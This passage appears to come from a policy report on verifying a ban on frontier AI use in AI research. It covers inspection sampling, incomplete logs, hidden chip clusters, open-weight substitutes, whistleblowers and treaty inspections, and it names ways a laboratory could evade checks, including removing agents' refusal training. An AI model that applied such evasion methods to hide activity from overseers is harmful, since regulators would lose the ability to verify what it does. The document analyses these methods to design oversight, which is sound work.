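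Each attempt would also take longer. For example, an agent might change some code and test it every 30 seconds, while a researcher who carries each error message back to the model might take five minutes. A fault that needs 100 attempts to fix would then take the agent 50 minutes and the researcher more than eight hours.

Some jobs would take too long to do by hand. Copying out 100,000 maths problems with solutions, at 300 words each and 40 words a minute, would take one person 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Someone could copy text far faster by photographing the screen with a phone that converts the picture to text. The laboratory would have to keep phones out of the room where people use the model, or accept that people can use them to copy whole files of code.

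Research would slow down by far less than 150-fold, because the supply of chips already limits the number of experiments, and a few good ideas matter more than many routine fixes. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic would work about 40 percent more slowly without AI. The slowdown would be 30 percent if hand-carried advice preserved a quarter of what AI now adds, and 20 percent if it preserved half. Both shares are guesses, but even the higher one leaves a noticeable slowdown.

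The separation would also mean that a person had to copy every suggestion across before it could be used in an experiment, even if she didn't understand all of it. A full ban that people got around in this way would work much like a human-direction rule, and would still break the loop in which agents improve their successors faster than people can follow.

### What legitimate work would suffer?

Safety researchers often need to run the model on the research cluster. To find out whether it would sabotage a training run, they have to let it work on something that looks like one. Studying its internal activity also requires having its parameters on chips they control. A strict separation would stop both kinds of work, although neither is meant to make the next model more capable.

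OpenAI's experience suggests that keeping the model away from research systems would be expensive and would slow research. OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to frontier research, and that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so some of that work had presumably been delayed too.

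A sealed cluster for approved safety projects would reduce the harm. It would hold a copy of the model and some chips, and nobody who worked there could also work on training the next model. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI development computing in one week of July, so the cluster would not have to be huge. Staff could send out warnings and test results as written reports. A new training method would need separate approval, as would other research on how to train safer models.

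Product engineers would lose AI help with shared code such as the kernel. The laboratory could avoid this by keeping two copies of that code, but it would then have to fix many faults twice.

Security work is harder to do under this rule. The agents that attacked OpenAI's research environment found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression program, as well as weaknesses in the company's own systems. Agents can't search a research cluster for security holes if they're kept out of it. The laboratory could admit them for a few days at a time, with no access to the next model's training code or data, and let an inspector read every transcript. But training code can contain security holes too, and a person would have to look for those without the model's help.

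## How likely would an inspection be to catch a breach?

An inspector with complete records would probably catch a laboratory that often broke the ban, even if she read fewer than one session in 200. If the laboratory kept the forbidden sessions out of the records, reading more of the records wouldn't help, and she would have to rely mostly on the laboratory's staff.

### One month's sessions

Suppose a laboratory under a full ban runs a million agent sessions a month, and 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000, break the rule. The inspector has a complete list of the sessions, picks some at random and reads the transcripts.

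If p is the share of sessions that break the rule, the chance that one random session follows it is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all do is (1 − p)^n. The inspector's chance of drawing at least one breach is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 95 percent when p = 0.001 and n = 3,000. The size of the laboratory hardly matters, because 3,000 transcripts would give her the same chance if there were ten million sessions with the same share of breaches.

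She won't recognise every breach she reads, since some researchers describe their work vaguely. If she recognises 80 percent, the 0.001 in the formula becomes 0.0008, and her chance with 3,000 transcripts falls to 91 percent. To get back to 95 percent, she would have to read about 3,750 transcripts, which would take nearly eight working weeks at five minutes each.

The inspector will also flag some lawful sessions. If she wrongly flags 1 percent of them, a sample of 3,000 sessions will produce about 30 false flags and two or three true ones. A regulator who punished people based on a flag alone would therefore be wrong more than nine times in ten. Somebody has to follow up each flag by looking at the code changed in the session and asking the person responsible what it was for.

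In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that an AI system could screen a laboratory's code, experiment logs and documents, and report to the inspector only what bears on compliance. If the system read all million sessions and made errors at the same rates as the inspector, it would flag 800 breaches and 9,990 lawful sessions. The inspector could then read a sample of about 50 flagged sessions and have a 95 percent chance of recognising a breach. She would probably flag lawful sessions by mistake more often in this group, because those that confuse the software are likely to confuse a person too. Scher adds that outsiders would need to know that the screening happened every time, and that nobody had tricked the system or trained it to ignore breaches.

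### When the forbidden sessions are missing

Suppose the logs are missing 200,000 sessions, a fifth of all use, and every breach is among them. The inspector has no chance of finding a breach in her 3,750 transcripts. Even if she read all 800,000 logged sessions, she would find none and would wrongly flag about 8,000.

The inspector might not notice that the logs were incomplete. Her sample would give her about 37 flags, all false, while complete logs would have given her about 40, three of them true, and a difference that small could easily be chance. After following up every flag, she would have found no breaches at the laboratory that hid them, so it would look more compliant than one that kept complete logs.

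The table shows the effect of changing one assumption. The figures for the largest samples take into account that she never draws the same session twice.

| What changes | Chance of catching a breach with 3,750 transcripts | Transcripts needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 1,000 breaches, 80 percent recognised | 95 percent | 3,750 |
| She recognises only 40 percent | 78 percent | 7,500 |
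| 10,000 breaches | Almost 100 percent | 370 |
| 100 breaches | 26 percent | 37,000 |
| 10 breaches | 3 percent | 320,000 |
| Logs lack a fifth of sessions, at random | 95 percent | 3,750 |
| Logs lack a fifth of sessions, including 900 of the 1,000 breaches | 31 percent | 30,000 |
| Logs lack a fifth of sessions, including every breach | None | No number is enough |

The most important assumption is that the logs include the forbidden sessions. Random losses would not distort the calculation, because they remove lawful and forbidden sessions in the same proportion. But a laboratory could defeat the inspection by omitting just the 1,000 breaches. The compute balance in the earlier example would not reveal even 200,000 missing sessions, because 1.3 million fit within its measuring error.

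Poor recognition is easier to deal with because the inspector can measure it by slipping known breaches into the sample and counting how many her reviewers find. That test won't cover disguises she hasn't thought of, and a request that nobody could recognise as a breach, such as the question about sorting a list, is no more likely to be caught than a missing one.

Scher reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring what models are asked to do. Many companies already run filters for forbidden uses, so adding AI development to the list would be fairly easy, but it would be hard to prove to an outside inspector that the filters cover everything.

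The laboratory could also move the forbidden work to chips it never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. It estimates that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for worldwide, so a hidden cluster could have at most roughly a million chips. Research experiments need far fewer. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

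### One researcher or the whole laboratory

A researcher who breaks the ban ten times a month has a 3 percent chance of being caught in a given month, and about 30 percent over a year. But ten sessions a month will seldom improve the next model much, though one of them might produce an important idea. Sampling is better at detecting regular use of the model than an isolated breach. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking that an AI provider ran the model it says it ran, recommends random spot-checks because they can reveal systemic problems without the overhead of checking every output.

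A laboratory-wide programme would put thousands of forbidden sessions in the logs, and its managers would have to hide them. They would need cooperation from the researchers and from the people who run the agent platform, the chips and the accounts. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini.

Suppose each person who knows about the programme has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 5 percent if five people know, and 94 percent if 287 people know. The real figure for a large group is probably lower, because colleagues who own shares in the same company and fear the same managers tend to keep quiet together.

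Automation makes a secret easier to keep. If agents did most of the work and only 20 people knew, the chance would fall to 18 percent. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still be involved, such as managers, data-centre staff and those who oversee the agents. They also mention requiring companies to train the agents to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could remove that training, but this would add one more person who might talk.

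### What staff could tell an inspector

Suppose a flagged session shows an agent repairing the code that feeds data into a training run. The researcher says the repair was for the small drug-discovery model, which the rule allows. The inspector could ask her which files the chemists use, then ask a chemist the same question in another room. The inspector could also ask a researcher who claims to have written some code without AI to explain how it works.

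Baker and colleagues think colluding staff may struggle to lie convincingly in interviews like these. Honest people also disagree about what happened six weeks ago, so an inspector who finds a mismatch should go back to the records. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to agreed subjects to protect trade secrets. A lie detector wouldn't help much. Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable, although the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require them for all their personnel.

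Interviews depend on the inspector asking the right questions, and a whistleblower can tell her what those are. But employees may not know that their company has lied, so Baker and colleagues suggest letting them read some of its claims in confidence. A researcher who saw the statement "The training team made no use of the model in May" would know whether it was false. Baker and colleagues also want inspectors to meet employees regularly in person, which makes it harder for a company to keep potential whistleblowers away from inspectors. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that interviews and whistleblower programmes could both be ready within a year, while many technical checks needed several years.

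Whistleblowers have patchy legal protection. According to Scher and colleagues, the EU's AI Act extends existing European whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. In the United States, IFP is asking Congress to legislate on whistleblower protections, as part of IFP's proposals on automated AI research. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further. It would forbid companies and governments to dismiss, blacklist or sue whistleblowers, and would cancel any secrecy agreement that prevented them from reporting. It would cover contractors and suppliers as well as employees.

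Whistleblower protection usually depends on there being a law the employer could have broken. An employee who revealed that Anthropic had ignored its voluntary 14-day wait would be reporting a broken promise, so she might have trouble showing that the law protected her.

Paying whistleblowers could also help. Scher's model is the programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, runs under the Dodd-Frank Act. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. On a $50 million fine, the reward would be $5 million to $15 million. A researcher whose shares in the laboratory are worth more than that might still lose money by reporting a breach. If the penalty is a delay to the next training run rather than a fine, the law would have to provide another source of money for rewards.

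### Hiring, spending and better models

If a laboratory under the ban hired no extra researchers but kept up its old pace and spent as much as before on internal inference, an inspector would have reason to ask why. Scher lists hiring and chip rentals among the signs that financial intelligence could pick up. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing a company's cash flows and checking whether its story makes sense, for example if a major AI company claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

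These signs help in choosing where to look, but each has innocent explanations. Scher and Thiergart name hacking and AI development as two important uses of a powerful model that may be hard to detect from outside, AI development because it needn't have any visible effect on the economy.

A surprisingly good new model could also point to a breach, but it would be weaker evidence under an end-use restriction than under the treaty Scher has in mind. Scher proposes that outsiders test new models for unexplained gains. Under that treaty, governments would limit both training and research, so any marked improvement would suggest that someone had broken a limit. An end-use restriction leaves the laboratory free to buy chips, data and other companies' tools, hire people, try new ideas and get help from any model the rule allows. Any of these could produce a better model.

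A surprisingly good model would be only weak evidence of a breach. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the inspector sees a 20 percent chance that the laboratory is breaking the ban. She expects a cheating laboratory to produce such a model 40 percent of the time and a compliant one to do so 25 percent of the time. If one appears, she should raise her estimate only to 29 percent (0.08 divided by 0.28). That may justify reading more transcripts, but not a penalty. Scher likewise treats test results as grounds for further investigation and not as definitive evidence, partly because nobody can predict well how much a given change in training will improve a model.

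Evaluators can disagree even about whether progress has sped up. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, although Epoch AI had found no speed-up.

### Using a different model

A researcher who can't use the newest model can switch to another one, which a top-model ban allows. A full ban forbids the switch, provided it also covers models that the laboratory rents or downloads.

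Substitutes for the newest model leave different kinds of evidence. If the laboratory runs an older model, its use appears in the same logs as the newest model's. Using a rival's service leaves an invoice and a record at the rival, unless the researcher pays for it herself. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may run on her own computer and leave no trace anywhere else. Scher notes that small open-weight models are especially hard to detect. Governments could restrict chips to running approved models, but the closest precedent Scher gives is the software that stops people copying films and music, which has worked poorly.

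A breach is harder to prove if the ban allows the use of other AI models. AI-written code in the next model's training system isn't proof of a breach if an older model was allowed to write it. A researcher could copy an answer from the newest model and credit the older one, and the inspector could disprove that claim only if the laboratory had logged the session with the newest model.

A substitute for the banned model could also let the laboratory finish its next model almost on time, even if the inspector caught every breach. If the substitute provided three quarters of the help, the 40 percent slowdown that METR's estimates imply for Anthropic would shrink to 10 percent.

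### Who should have to prove what?

Suppose the records for May skip from session 610,000 to session 650,000, and the laboratory says a disk failed. Neither the inspector nor the laboratory can show whether any of the 40,000 missing sessions broke the rule.

Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a government can give a credible account of what a particular team does, but can hardly show that no other team is doing something forbidden. The same is true of a company. An honest laboratory would therefore fail if the law required it to prove that it had never broken the ban. But if the whole burden of proof fell on the inspector, a dishonest laboratory could avoid being caught by deleting its records.

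The fairest division of responsibility requires the laboratory to keep complete records and explain any gaps, and the inspector to prove a breach. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to treat a party that refuses to cooperate. Inspectors can presume that it has broken the main rule, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation, or the law can make the refusal a separate offence. A separate offence suits missing records better, because a disk failure can destroy records even when the laboratory has kept the ban.

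How large the penalty for missing records should be is harder to settle. Suppose a proven breach delays the laboratory's next training run by six months, and intact records would give the inspector a 95 percent chance of proving it. A guilty laboratory that deletes its records then avoids an average of 5.7 months of delay. If the penalty for missing records is shorter than that, the laboratory is better off deleting them, but a delay of nearly six months is very harsh for a laboratory that lost its records to a failed disk.

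The law could reduce this problem by making it harder to lose records unnoticed. Scher suggests keeping a signed ledger of a laboratory's code for later audit. A laboratory could do the same with its transcripts by sending the regulator a hash of each one as the session ends. The regulator would learn nothing about the contents but would notice if the laboratory later altered or deleted a transcript. The hashes would not reveal sessions that the laboratory never recorded.

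With that in place, an unexplained gap could lead to a delay of a few weeks the first time and several months if it happened again. Until the question was settled, the regulator could read a larger sample or cut off the research staff's access to the model. None of this would require proof of a forbidden use, just as the "unverified" rating in export checks doesn't. The treaty draft is stricter, requiring governments to switch off AI chips whenever inspectors can't get enough assurance about their use. Switching off the chips of a company with millions of customers would be out of proportion to one gap in the logs.

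### Inspectors at home and from abroad

A domestic regulator could investigate the failed disk much more thoroughly. Under a suitable law, she could demand the disk itself, the repair records and the cloud company's bill, and question the engineer under oath. She could also get a rival's customer records to check for substitution, and ask a court for a search warrant.

She could also punish lies, which may be easier to prove than the breach they conceal. Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way or planned. The proposal follows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes American chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts every quarter and sets criminal penalties for false statements. Scher concedes that such statements would be ineffective against a highly competent cheat. Even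 so, a manager hiding a breach would have to find five people willing to sign a false statement.

A foreign inspector can't compel anyone to produce a document or answer a question, so she depends on what the treaty and the host government allow. Governments have reasons to refuse even when they are innocent. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the problem is self-reinforcing in AI, because limits on what inspectors see leave doubt about compliance, which a treaty's opponents at home can use to demand still more access.

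The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues shows how limited inspectors' access might be. A government must admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, but both sides have to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. Each inspection also needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, but a researcher's home government may oversee the interview. This oversight protects the researcher from mistreatment but may also stop her from saying anything useful.

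The host government may itself want the laboratory to cheat, in which case other countries would have little reason to trust its regulator's findings. The draft therefore relies heavily on spying and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project but perhaps not one with a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A researcher who reports her government's laboratory to a foreign power may have to leave the country, so they would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel documents.
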